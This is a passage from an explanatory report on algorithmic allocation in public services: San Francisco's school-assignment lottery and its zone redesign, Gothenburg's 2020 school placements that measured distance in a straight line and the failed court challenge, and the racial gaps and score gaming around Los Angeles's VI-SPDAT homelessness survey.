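*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) examined the records of 4,594 children who applied that year. Of those with the priority, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the rest. But at the schools where the priority children enrolled, an average of 45.0% of third graders met the state standard in English, compared with 57.2% at other children's schools. The average for schools in the priority children's own neighbourhoods was 31.6%, so the gain was substantial, although citywide choice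 might have produced some of it without any priority.

The San Francisco school district's first stated goal was to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools. But by 2018, segregation had increased, and many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 52% of elementary pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, a common measure of poverty. At more than 70% of schools, the share of pupils who qualified differed from that average by more than 15%.

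Meanwhile, most children got their first choice and almost three-quarters got some school on their list, according to San Francisco Public Press' *As Parents Get More Choice, S.F. Schools Resegregate*. In December 2018, the Board of Education decided the system was not working as intended and voted to design a new one.

### Assumptions about families

To find out what had gone wrong, Robertson and colleagues compared the assumptions behind the system with the experience of people who used it. They interviewed 13 parents and read 128 of parents' Reddit posts. The interviews provide little evidence about the families the priority was meant for. Of the 12 parents who gave their details, all lived in a household with at least one university graduate, one had a low income and none was Black. Evidence about poorer families comes mainly from the application records.

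The theory assumes that parents already know how they would rank the schools. In practice they had to research them, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. Information about the schools was inconsistent and scattered across websites. Pulse Uganda's *San Francisco had an ambitious plan to tackle school segregation*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes two cooks, Melvin Canas and Delfina Ramirez, who took unpaid time off to visit more than a dozen schools. They listed 15, and their daughter was assigned to their second-to-last choice, where fewer than a third of students met state standards.

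Not everyone can spend that much time. In 2018–19, white applicants listed 15.9 programmes on average, Asian applicants 7.3, Latino applicants 6.1 and Black applicants 3.4. Robertson and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 and suggest that it may reflect more strategic behaviour among privileged families. Long lists are weak evidence of strategy, since even a family without one should list every school it would accept. Families with the priority also had less need for a long list, because almost all of them got their first choice. But Allman and colleagues found that the differences by race and income remained after accounting for the priority.

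Designers also expected parents to accept a disappointing result once someone explained the procedure. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood it. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," said one. Another had heard from some parents that you should list as many schools as possible, and from others that you should list only two. Parents who disliked their result could enter further rounds, but some got the same school each time with no explanation. On Reddit, parents recommended going to the enrolment office repeatedly, or staying on waiting lists until ten days into the school year.

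Some of this suspicion may have been justified. Robertson and colleagues describe the algorithm as strategy-proof because it was a variant of top trading cycles, the method Boston had rejected. But Allman and colleagues, who worked with the district, found that the version it used was not strategy-proof and allowed justified envy. The district switched to deferred acceptance in 2019 on their advice.

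Travel was another problem. Any child could apply to any school, but priority did not help families who could not get there every morning. A district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill to a mother who had no car and whose child had special needs. Still, about 75% of children who received the priority enrolled outside the low-scoring areas, so distance does not explain everything.

Some economists hoped that choice would push unpopular schools to improve. This works only if parents judge schools by their quality. Robertson and colleagues found that parents relied heavily on each other's opinions, and some Reddit users thought that better-off families dismissed good schools because of racist and classist stereotypes. Many parents also used test scores, which correlate with the wealth and race of a school's students. Schools ended up with from 100 to nearly 700 students, and the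 smallest struggled to get the money or applicants they needed to recover.

Parents who wanted their local school could not count on getting a place either. Some attendance areas had more children than seats, and local children had only third-ranked priority, so they often did not get in. Some neighbourhoods had children enrolled at all 72 schools.

The priority was based on the assumption that children living in low-scoring areas are disadvantaged. That becomes less true when better-off families move in, and these families get the same priority as their neighbours. Allman and colleagues warn in a footnote that in heavily gentrifying areas the priority may go to "unintended families". They do not estimate how many, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was.

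### Designing a replacement

The board wanted a system that would produce diversity, short journeys and predictable results. Allman and colleagues tested whether the district could achieve these goals by dividing the city into zones and letting families choose only among the schools in their own zone.

They built the zones from the 58 attendance areas. Software assigned each area to a zone and searched for maps that made the largest shortage of seats in any zone as small as possible. Every zone had to be connected, similar in size to the others and close to the city's average mix of pupils. For example, if *A* is the citywide share of children eligible for subsidised lunches, the share in each zone had to fall between *δA* and *ΔA*. Setting *δ* to 0.8 and *Δ* to 1.2 would let a zone's share differ from the citywide share by up to a fifth.

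To predict how families would choose among the schools still open to them, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the lists families submitted from 2014 to 2018. They used it to generate lists for the children who applied for 2018–19, then simulated each policy with 100 different lotteries. Zones with four to six schools largely reproduced the segregation of the surrounding housing, while zones with nine to eleven gave families enough choice to sort themselves into segregated schools again. Zones with six to eight schools worked best, which meant dividing the city into about nine zones.

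Even these zones did little without reserved seats. The version with reserves sorted children into three groups by the characteristics of their city block, and set aside seats at each school in proportion to each group's share of the zone. A third policy kept citywide choice but gave priority by group at every school. In the table, a school is high-poverty if its share of children eligible for subsidised lunches was more than 15% above the district average.

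| | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones with reserves | Citywide choice with new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children who attend high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school | 1.39 miles | 1.35 miles | 1.29 miles | 1.91 miles |
| Children who travel three miles or more | 14% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Children who get one of their top three choices | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |

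Zones without reserves increased socioeconomic segregation on one measure, the share of children who would have had to change schools for every school to match the district's socioeconomic mix. That share was 30% under the existing system, 35% under zones without reserves, and 23% under zones with reserves.

These results come from a simulation, and reducing choice is risky in a city where nearly 20% of families who apply to public schools choose a private or charter school instead. But the researchers tested their model against families' real first choices, and the difference between 29% and 11% is large.

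A later version of the study appeared in November 2026, and Roth (2026) reproduces its abstract in *School choice in San Francisco*. No policy did best on every goal. The abstract reports that citywide choice can reduce segregation even further than zones if the district combines reserves with priority for children who live nearby, but families then have less idea where their child will go.

### How much an assignment rule can do

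There is a good case for not blaming the algorithm. It can only assign seats in existing schools, and it can't change where families live. Schools will be as segregated as the housing if every child attends the nearest one, and as segregated as families' choices if every family chooses. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) reports that the district largely attributed its failure to racial and socioeconomic segregation in what families asked for. The algorithm was built to satisfy those requests as far as the priorities allowed, and it did that well.

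Families were not necessarily wrong to request the schools they did. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council raised concerns that Black students faced racism in diverse classrooms too. A parent may sensibly choose a school where their child will not be one of two or three Black pupils, and that choice may leave the city more segregated.

Schools and programmes are also in the wrong places, as the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) acknowledged in 2026. Its *Study Session 1 Recap* reports that some neighbourhoods have too few seats for their children while others have empty ones, and that about 40% of elementary seats belong to citywide or language programmes not tied to any neighbourhood. Robertson and colleagues agree that algorithms have limits here. An algorithm can fill an unpopular school only by overriding what some families want, and it cannot improve that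 school's teaching.

This defence explains why San Francisco's priority disappointed, but it does not show that every other rule would have disappointed too. In the simulations, which used the same homes and schools and preferences estimated from the same families, some rules cut the concentration of minority children in high-poverty schools by more than half. *School Choice and Segregation* (Rothstein, Umosen and Walters, 2026) reports a similar result for Oakland, where making it easier for low-income children to enter the schools they prefer in high-income neighbourhoods could dramatically reduce segregation without lowering the overall share of students offered a preferred school.

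Oakland's result depends on low-income families wanting seats they can't get because local children have priority. In San Francisco, children from low-scoring areas already ranked above local children, and 96% of them got their first choice, so strengthening their priority could hardly have changed anything. The alternatives that worked in the simulations either covered many more children or limited where everyone could apply. Both would have been worse for families who were doing well under the existing system.

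### Back to neighbourhood schools

The board adopted the zone plan in December 2020, after two years of work that, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy*, included 11 committee meetings and 12 community workshops. The zones were supposed to start in 2024–25 but have never come into use. The board had approved the policy without a map, and drawing one proved difficult. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, observe that people often struggle to say what they want from zones before they have seen feasible ones. SFUSD postponed the start to 2026–27 in its *September 2022 Announcement* and then, citing "district circumstances", dropped that date in its *April 2025 Update*.

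On 13 October 2026, the board voted 5–2 to have staff write a policy that guarantees every child a seat at an elementary school near home. Families could still apply to some schools with special programmes, such as language immersion (Boehm, 2026, *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*). Superintendent Maria Su argued that families should not have to "roll the dice". According to KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026), the board made this decision despite broad support among parents for keeping the right to apply anywhere. Parents disliked the lottery too, but many doubted that the new system would work (Boehm, 2026, *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*).

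When the district began the redesign, it considered a similar plan that would have sent each child to the neighbourhood school unless the family applied elsewhere. Allman and colleagues dropped the idea because early simulations showed no improvement in diversity. The 2026 plan would give families fewer ways to opt out of their neighbourhood school, so enrolment would probably follow housing even more closely.

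The district now focuses more on the schools themselves and promises to invest in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved. The board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027. The new system would begin with children who enrol for 2028–29, and San Francisco will keep using citywide choice until then.

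## Gothenburg, 2020: the wrong distance and a court case that failed

A promise of a school near home, like the one San Francisco's board now wants to make, depends on how the city measures distance. Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, lies on both sides of a large river. In spring 2020 its school department used software to allocate places for the first time. The software measured distance in a straight line, so it could count a school across the river as close even if a child would need a tram, a bus and a boat to get there.

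Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who studies digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, is the parent of an affected child. She sued the city and lost, and she describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025). Much of the detail comes from her, a party to the dispute, but the city's statements and its auditors' criticism support her main points.

### What counted as near

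Under the Swedish Education Act, a municipality must place a child at the school the parents ask for, unless that would override another child's legitimate claim to a school near home. The Act doesn't define "near home". It also doesn't say how to measure distance, as the municipalities' association pointed out in *HFD 2015 ref 50* (2015), a case before the country's highest administrative court, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen.

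That case came from Lund, where the municipality gave the places at a popular school to the children who lived nearest. It turned away a boy who lived 2.2 km from the school and 3.2 km from the alternative. Some children it admitted lived 650 metres from the school and 900 metres from the alternative. The court held that Lund could not set aside parents' wishes merely because other children lived nearer.

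Under Gothenburg's own limits, a school was near home if it was within about 2 km for the youngest children, 4 km for years 4 to 6, and 8 km for years 7 to 9. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020) says these distances are measured along the walking or cycling route. According to Kronblad, Swedish case law also requires cities to measure distance this way when they use it to rank children.

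### The placements of 30 April

Parents received the decisions on the afternoon of 30 April, just before a long weekend. Kronblad's son's class was split across eight lower secondary schools. Four classmates from the same block got places at four different schools. About a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, got places across the river on Lindholmen. In earlier years staff had allocated places using spreadsheets, and for more than a decade all the children from her son's primary school had gone on to the same lower secondary school.

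About 12,000 pupils were due for a placement that year, and 89% of families submitted a list of schools. In the city's preliminary figures, 78% got their first choice, down from 88% the year before, and 13%, or about 1,400 children, got none of their choices, up from 4%. The city warned that the two years were hard to compare because families could list five schools in 2020 and only three in 2019. But longer lists should have made it easier to get at least one listed school, so the difference makes the rise in children who got none look worse. About 875 families appealed.

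On 19 May the city began sending new offers to about 70 children entering year 4 whom it had placed too far from home, and it apologised publicly the next day. The offers also went to families who had not appealed, and the city promised that no child would lose a place they wanted to keep. By early summer the department had admitted ignoring its own 8 km limit, and it offered to find new places for the 450 children whose schools were further away.

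### How one wrong distance can misplace three children

Suppose Elsa lives on the south bank of a river, and Omar and Ida live on the north bank. Three schools have one seat each. The walking distances, in kilometres, are as follows:

| | Quay School (south bank) | Dock School (north bank) | Hill School (north bank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | 1.2 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Omar | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Ida | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

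The software tries to place each child at the nearest school. If two children compete for a seat, the one who lives nearer gets it and the other tries the next-nearest school. With the correct distances, Elsa goes to Quay, Omar to Dock and Ida to Hill.

We now replace Elsa's 7 km walk to Dock with the 0.9 km straight line across the water and keep every other number the same.

1. Dock is now Elsa's nearest school on paper, and she appears to live nearer to it than Omar does. She gets the seat.
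2. Omar tries Hill. He lives nearer to it than Ida does, so he gets that seat.
3. Ida tries Dock, where Elsa has the seat, and then Quay, the only school with a free one. She has to cross the river, and her walk is 11 km.

One wrong distance has put all three children in the wrong schools, although the software had the right distances for the other two. Omar's parents would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because his school is only 1.8 km away. Ida's parents would have reason to suspect one, but if they asked why she did not get into Hill, the city could truthfully answer that another child lived nearer.

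In this example, the error does harm only because the software doesn't take account of what families want. If it had asked them, Elsa's parents would have listed Quay first, and she would have got in. In an article for FEPS (2025), a European policy foundation, Kronblad writes that Gothenburg's system also used only straight-line distance, when it should have used parents' choices and walking distances. Even a system that starts from parents' choices needs correct distances, because it uses them to rank children at popular schools.

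The example also shows a weakness in the city's repair. If these three children were starting lower secondary school, Ida would get a new offer because her school is more than 8 km away, but Elsa would not, because her walk is 7 km, even though the original error affected her.

The number of children the error affected is uncertain. Kronblad estimates that about 700 spent all of lower secondary at the wrong school, but she does not explain how she arrived at that figure, and elsewhere she writes of thousands of wrong placements. The count of 450 children beyond the limit is firmer, but it excludes children like Omar, whose schools were close enough to look normal. A reliable count would require rerunning the whole allocation with walking distances, much as Dur and colleagues reran Boston's under different rules.

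### What the auditors found

In March 2021 the city's auditors gave the political committee responsible for schools the more severe of their two grades of criticism. They had found serious shortcomings in its handling of school choice but still recommended discharging the committee from liability (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021).

According to Kronblad's summary, headteachers and the software's developers had warned the department that the system was using straight-line distances, but the department ignored them. The system also took too little account of parents' choices and had the wrong addresses for some schools. The department's own rules required a supervisor to review every decision that went against a family's wishes. This did not happen, so the person who formally made those decisions had never seen them.

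Staff did only a few spot checks before sending out the results. The department had avoided a fuller review because it feared, with some reason, that administrators would be tempted to change individual placements. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that outside reviewers later found that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on case officers. The reviewers found no child in their sample who had got a place wrongly as a result, but they found that instructions had changed during the work, so staff had not treated all cases alike.

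However, staff can check for errors without having the power to move individual children. A list of every placement beyond the city's own distance limits would have shown that something was wrong, and the department needed such a list a few weeks later anyway to make its new offers.

In Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020), the department promised to plan school capacity better, give politicians more information, and change its rules to follow the Education Act more clearly. By 2024, 84% of families who listed schools got their first choice and 94% got one of their choices, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola 2024* (2024).

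### Kronblad's lawsuit

Kronblad sued in May 2020, ten months before the auditors reported. An appeal against her son's placement could have helped only him, so she asked the city's administrative court to review whether the code and the whole decision-making process were legal. If she had won, the city would have had to allocate all the places again.

She argued that the system had disregarded parents' choices and used straight-line distances, and that the errors had spread across the city. She also argued that software had made the decisions, which Swedish law did not allow municipalities to automate until July 2022.

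To prove this she needed the algorithm. She asked the city for it in about 20 emails, but the city neither provided it nor formally refused. Each family knew only its own address, choices and result, so parents could see a pattern only by sharing this information with each other. Kronblad gave the court a list of actual placements and a statistical analysis of them, and inferred the rule that must have produced them.

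The city replied that the software had only supported officials' decisions, and that the city had done its best to take parents' choices into account. It submitted no evidence for either claim. The court held that, because the two sides disagreed about the facts, Kronblad had to prove that software had made the decisions. It found her analysis insufficient and dismissed the case without examining the algorithm.

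The court's position has some merit. A complainant in this type of case normally has to show that a decision was unlawful, and a pattern of placements can't show whether a person or a computer made the decisions. An official working from a table of straight-line distances could have produced the same results. But the passage of the judgment that Kronblad quotes deals only with automation. Using straight-line distances was wrong whether a person or a computer applied them, and the pattern of placements was much better evidence of that error.

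Swedish courts can also shift the burden of proof to the municipality. In 2024 the same court cited a 2010 precedent under which a municipality may have to explain the basis of its decision, depending on the decision and the objections to it. So the court could probably have asked Gothenburg for a fuller explanation in 2020.

Kronblad made a similar argument when she appealed, and added that the court had failed in its duty to investigate. The appeal court refused to hear the case. She then appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, with the auditors' report as new evidence. It also refused, without giving reasons, so no court ever ruled on whether the code was lawful.

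### What an individual appeal can do

An appeal against a single placement could not have repaired the system either. If Ida's parents took the city to court, the city could show that Omar lives nearer to Hill. The decision about Ida follows correctly from the earlier ones. The mistake is in one of those earlier decisions, about a child her parents have never heard of.

Even if the court annulled Ida's placement, Hill would still be full. Ida cannot go there until Omar leaves, Omar cannot go to Dock until Elsa leaves, and Elsa cannot go to Quay until Ida leaves. Someone has to move all three at once, and a court that hears one child's case cannot do that. In a real city, spare seats would let some children in this position move, but only if their families appealed or the city chose to contact them.

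Gothenburg's promise that every child could keep their place also ruled out moving everyone. One can reasonably defend such a promise. In the Lund case, the municipalities' association argued that annulling one child's placement affects the rights of others, and that a municipality should not have to move one pupil to make room for another. By late May, Gothenburg's families had had their decisions for weeks, and many were presumably content with them.

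An appeal can get a school placement annulled. Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), the court that had heard Kronblad's case, annulled one in each of two judgments from June 2024. Both cases concerned "guarantee places" rather than straight-line distance. The city had been giving these places to children who had no school, or only one, within its distance limits, and it put them at the top of the list, ahead of children with an older sibling at the school. But the city's published rules gave siblings the highest priority, followed by two measures of distance and then a lottery, and the court found that these rules did not provide for guarantee places.

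The guarantee was sensible, because a child with only one school nearby has more to lose, but the city was wrong to use a priority that was not in its rules. By the same reasoning, using straight-line distances in 2020 might have been unlawful simply because the rules specified the walking or cycling route.

These families won partly because the city explained in its defence how it had ranked the children, so they did not need to reconstruct the method themselves. But they did not win a place at the school they wanted. In the other judgment by Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), the court refused to consider a parent's request for a particular school, because it can annul a municipality's decision but not replace it.

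A government inquiry had proposed abolishing the right to appeal school placements (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, *Remissyttrande över betänkandet En mer likvärdig skola*, 2020). That would have removed one of the few ways to find out that a city is not following its own rules.

### Who should have to prove it

Kronblad later studied the case with Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring of the Stockholm School of Economics. They argue it is an example of "organizational ignoring", in which public institutions prevent themselves and others from seeing an algorithm's faults instead of dealing with them (Stockholm School of Economics' *Justice blind to algorithms?* gives a short account). The school department dismissed warnings and did not check the results. It then withheld the algorithm and described the system as a support tool. The courts applied procedures designed for decisions by officials and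 never asked to see the code.

The researchers distinguish the social injustice of giving children the wrong school places from the legal injustice of leaving them no way to have those placements corrected. Kronblad considers the legal injustice more serious, because some errors are inevitable when public bodies adopt new technology.

This describes the sequence of events well but explains the motives less convincingly. Kronblad herself thinks the miscoding was probably unintentional, and a court that applies the usual burden of proof is not necessarily ignoring anything. The study also covers only one case, in which one of the researchers was the plaintiff.

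The system was simple and used no machine learning, so the technology does not explain why it was so hard to challenge. In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, a reply to one of Kronblad's articles, the Adam Smith Institute blames the local authority for the error. Kronblad does too, but her main complaint is that nobody could make the authority put things right.

In her chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's book, she proposes reversing the burden of proof when someone challenges an algorithmic decision, so that the authority would have to show that its system is lawful. She also wants courts to be able to review the code itself as well as individual decisions. She thinks making authorities publish their code would help, but individuals would still have to interpret it, which is almost impossible for them.

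Reversing the burden of proof would mean more work for authorities, which would have to answer weak complaints as well as strong ones. In this case the extra work would have been small, because the city could have settled the argument about distances by showing how its system calculated them. Kronblad had no way to show this. A harder problem is what a court should do after it finds a fault. If the judgment comes once 12,000 children have started the school year, the court must either annul thousands of placements or let the errors stand. A check before the decisions go out would avoid this choice.

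### Stockholm's formula

Stockholm tells families in more detail how it measures distance. According to the City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement*, it uses the traffic office's map of pedestrian and cycle paths, not roads, public transport or straight lines. For the youngest children, siblings of current pupils come first if they live within 2 km. The city ranks the other applicants by *relative proximity*:

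*distance to the alternative school − distance to the school applied for*

The alternative is the nearest other school that offers the right year group, and the child with the highest score gets the place. In the city's example, one child lives 700 metres from the school and 850 from the alternative, and scores 150. Another lives 500 metres from the school and 600 from the alternative, and scores 100. The first child gets the place despite living further away, because being refused would add more to that child's journey. The boy in Lund would have scored 1,000 by this formula, and the children who lived 650 metres from the school would have scored 250.

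The formula is fairer to children with no good alternative, but a wrong distance can badly distort a child's score. Elsa's correct score at Quay is 7.0 − 1.2 = 5.8 km, which would put her ahead of almost anyone. Using the straight-line distance to Dock makes it 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 km, as if she lived nearer to Dock than to Quay.

Stockholm's education board adopted its current criteria in April 2022, so they do not show that the city would have avoided Gothenburg's mistake in 2020. Gothenburg had also told families that it measured distance along walking routes, but its software did something else. Because Stockholm publishes the formula and a worked example, though, Elsa's parents could calculate her score themselves and challenge the city if it had used a different score. Omar's parents would find that his distances were all correct, but they still could not see the mistake about Elsa.

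## Los Angeles: a survey score for vulnerability

For about a decade, Los Angeles relied on the VI-SPDAT, a survey that scores homeless people's vulnerability from 0 to 17 based on their answers about their lives. People with the highest scores generally got priority for supportive housing. A measurement of how badly someone needs a home is much harder to check than Gothenburg's distance measurements, which anyone could verify with a map.

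### Why the federal government wanted a ranking

About 400 local bodies in the United States, called Continuums of Care, coordinate services for homeless people and apply for federal money to pay for them. In 2012 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began requiring them to use *coordinated entry*, in which a local service assesses people in a standard way and refers them to housing from one list. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) explains that HUD wanted homes to go to the people with the greatest need instead of whoever came first. A queue suits people who can turn up early and keep appointments, which is difficult for people with a severe mental illness.

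HUD let each area choose its own survey. In 2015 it named the VI-SPDAT as one way to comply, but warned that such tools were new and had little evidence behind them.

Los Angeles began building a common list in 2010, with trials on Skid Row, and by 2014 the system covered the whole county. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, a joint city and county agency, came to oversee it. About 69,000 people in the county were homeless on any given day in 2022. For *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*, Rice, Milburn and colleagues (2023), a team from two Los Angeles universities, studied several years of the authority's records. Of the people who took the survey, 8% got supportive housing within a year and 12% within two.

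### From answers to points

Community Solutions and OrgCode released the VI-SPDAT in 2013. They combined a longer assessment with an index of the risk of early death, which drew on research into why homeless people in Boston had died. They meant it as a quick screen for who should get the longer assessment first, but some areas seem to have used the score itself to decide who got housing.

In the Los Angeles version for adults, a case manager reads out the questions and adds up the points. *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System*, by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, describes 16 components worth one point each, plus a point for age.

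| Part of the survey | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping outside; long or repeated homelessness |
| Risks | 4 | Frequent use of emergency services; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation |
| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with washing or eating; homelessness that began with a broken relationship |
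| Wellness | 6 | Physical illness; mental illness; drinking or drug use; all three of these together; problems with medication; abuse or trauma |

Most components cover several questions, and one "yes" is usually enough for the point, so more or worse problems of the same kind add nothing. Someone who has been beaten up once scores the same for risk of harm as someone who has been beaten up every month and has also attempted suicide. One Los Angeles charity worked with a homeless person who was dying of cancer but might have scored low because they had not been homeless for long. In such cases, its staff appeal directly to the authority instead of relying on the score.

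The survey's makers recommended no housing for a score of 0 to 3, a temporary rent subsidy for 4 to 7, and an assessment for supportive housing for 8 or more. In Los Angeles, people who scored 8 to 11 could be considered for either a subsidy or supportive housing. When a home became vacant, staff called matchers looked for people who met the building's own conditions, such as being a veteran, starting with those who scored 17, 16 or 15. More than 33% of adults who scored 17 were recorded as matched to a permanent home and waiting to move in, compared with fewer than 9% of those who scored 11.

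The score did not determine every placement. Of the people who entered supportive housing in the year to June 2020, 14% had no score on file and another 5% had scored 7 or less.

### One person, two scores

Suppose Dana is 52 and lives in her car. She first takes the survey with a case manager she has just met, at a busy drop-in centre where other people can hear her answers. She talks about her lungs and her debts and says she became homeless because she lost her job, but she doesn't mention her drinking, her depression or an assault last winter. Her life is the same six months later, when she takes the survey again in a private office with someone she has come to trust.

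| Component | Dana's situation | Guarded | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping place | Her car | 1 | 1 |
| Time homeless | More than a year | 1 | 1 |
| Money | Owes a former landlord | 1 | 1 |
| Fulfilling activities | None | 1 | 1 |
| Physical health | Chronic lung disease | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of harm | Beaten up last winter | 0 | 1 |
| Substance use | Lost a shelter place through drinking | 0 | 1 |
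| Mental health | Could not cope alone because of depression | 0 | 1 |
| All three health problems | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Abuse or trauma | Lost her home after her son's death | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **10** |

Four admissions earn her five points, because the survey gives an extra point for the combination of physical illness, mental illness and substance use. If five other people on the list have scores of 14, 11, 9, 7 and 6, Dana moves from last place to third. The makers' guidance would now recommend assessing her for supportive housing instead of a temporary subsidy.

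The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* opens with the story of Chantel Jones, who spent most of four years in a shelter on Skid Row. Her first survey score was too low for housing, and when she asked why, her case manager didn't know. A couple of years later she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted more and revealed more about her drinking and mental health. Her score went up, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment.

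### Lower scores for Black and Latino people

The Markup obtained the results of more than 130,000 surveys from 2016 to 2022 through a public records request. It published its findings in 2023. These are the shares of people who scored in the top priority band in 2021 (for adults, a score of at least 12):

| | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young adults, on a separate version | 67% | 56% | 46% |

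The gaps appeared year after year. They shrank slightly when The Markup adjusted for age, sex, veteran status, area and year. On every component, Black adults were less likely than white adults to earn a point. The gap was widest for substance use, where 24% of Black adults and 35% of white adults got the point.

A gap in scores could exist even if the survey is unbiased. Black people make up about 9% of the county's population but 30% of its homeless people. If discrimination pushes Black people who would otherwise have coped into homelessness, homeless Black people might have fewer of the problems the survey covers.

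Rice and colleagues tested this by linking 71,747 surveys from 2015 to 2018 to county records and looking for any of five events in the two years after each survey: a visit to a county hospital, a mental health crisis, an arrest or probation, a diagnosis of addiction, or death. They adjusted the figures for people who had been given housing, since a home may prevent such events.

They first measured the survey's accuracy. For a randomly chosen pair of people, one who had such an event and one who did not, the survey had a 54% chance of giving the first person the higher score, compared with 50% for guessing.

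To measure bias, the researchers converted each score into a predicted probability *p* of a crisis, then averaged 1 − *p* among the people who went on to have one. The higher this average, the more the survey underestimated the group's risk. It was 54% for white people, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people. So among people who went on to have a crisis, Black people had received lower scores, on average, than white people.

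This is much better evidence of bias than the gap in scores, but it depends on which events are counted, and most are contacts with county agencies. If police arrest Black people more readily, the records overstate their vulnerability and therefore the bias, but the records understate both if Black people avoid county hospitals.

Other areas had similar gaps. Wilkey and colleagues analysed surveys from 2014 to 2018 in Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, Virginia. About 35% of white single adults scored 8 or more, compared with 31% of people of colour. The odds of a high score were 32% higher for white adults, which makes them 24% lower for people of colour. They wrongly describe people of colour as 32% less likely to get a high score. Across the three areas together, race did not significantly predict a high score for families.

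Rice and colleagues also summarise smaller studies. Courtney Cronley studied women who said that trauma or abuse had made them homeless. White women tended to score higher than Black women, although both groups were similarly likely to report trauma or abuse. Molly Brown and colleagues studied 1,495 adults in one Midwestern area and found that scores were unreliable when people took the survey again or a different worker gave it. The scores also did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness.

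The authority answered that the bias did not show up in who got housing. Rice and colleagues' figures support this to some extent, since 51% of the people placed in supportive housing from 2016 to 2018 were Black, a larger share than any cutoff on the survey would have produced. Building rules, case managers' appeals and other factors may have made up for Black applicants' low scores. But even if Black applicants as a group got their share of homes, one whom the survey underrated might have lost out to another with less need.

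### Why the scores differ

One likely cause is that people differ in how much they will disclose. Dennis Culhane, a social policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or police, perhaps because the questions are stigmatising. Some questions cover things that could get a person arrested or evicted. Homeless people had also learned to hide their problems. Wilkey and colleagues quote an assessor in Minnesota who recalled that staff used to tell clients to appear problem-free to get into a programme, but now needed them to be completely honest.

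People also can't report an illness that nobody has diagnosed. One point goes to people who don't take medication a doctor has told them to take, and someone who has never seen a doctor can't get the point that way. In Wilkey and colleagues' data, people of colour were less likely to get this point. Hospitals that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness had the same problem. None of these studies separated undiagnosed illness from illness that people chose not to mention, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Better interviews would only help with illness that people chose not to mention.

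The choice of harms also affects who gets points. According to Wilkey and colleagues, at least part of the survey grew out of research on long-term homeless people who were mostly white and male. White single adults were more likely to get the point on eight of the 16 components, and people of colour on three: sleeping outside, lacking fulfilling activities and having trouble with self-care. Wilkey and colleagues also question the point for homelessness that began with a broken relationship. Black Americans may have more relatives in their social networks and be less willing to blame them for a lost home, so strong family ties could lower their score by a point.

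Rice and colleagues faced a version of this problem when choosing their own measure of vulnerability. They considered using death alone, but their records captured only some deaths. The people whose deaths were recorded were much more likely to be white than the people who used the system, so a score built to predict those deaths could have favoured white applicants again.

### Case managers who know the scoring

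The case managers who fill in the form want their clients to get housing. Evelin Montoya, a matcher on Skid Row, told The Markup that some were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". The Markup also noticed a jump in the number of adults who scored 8, the score at which the form recommends an assessment for supportive housing, compared with 7. It did not investigate the cause, but case managers would produce this pattern if they found one more point for clients just below that score. Brown and colleagues suggested that such misreporting might help explain the unreliable scores they found.

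A client's score can rise without gaming. Jones gave truer answers the second time, so her new score reflected her claim better. Clients can ask for a new assessment, and the authority has guidance on how to do one. A case manager interviewed by Rice and colleagues warns clients about the questions a week or two ahead and explains why the programme is asking them again. This could lead a client to be more honest or to exaggerate, and nobody could tell which from the form alone.

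A false answer may sometimes correct an error in the score. A worker whose client is dying of cancer, which the survey barely counts, might add a few points to give that client the priority most people would agree they should have. But another client then drops down the list, perhaps one whose case manager started last week and has had no training. If enough workers do this, the top of the list fills with scores of 17, and the matchers can no longer use the score to choose between clients. As with the parents in Boston, people with well-informed helpers do better than those without.

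The authority's formal route for exceptions seems better, because the worker has to give reasons and someone else can compare them with other requests. It still favours clients with persistent case managers.

### Keeping the score secret

Los Angeles told case managers not to reveal how the survey worked. The 35-page packet they used contained the instruction "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS." The official reason was that people might feel alienated if staff referred to them as numbers.

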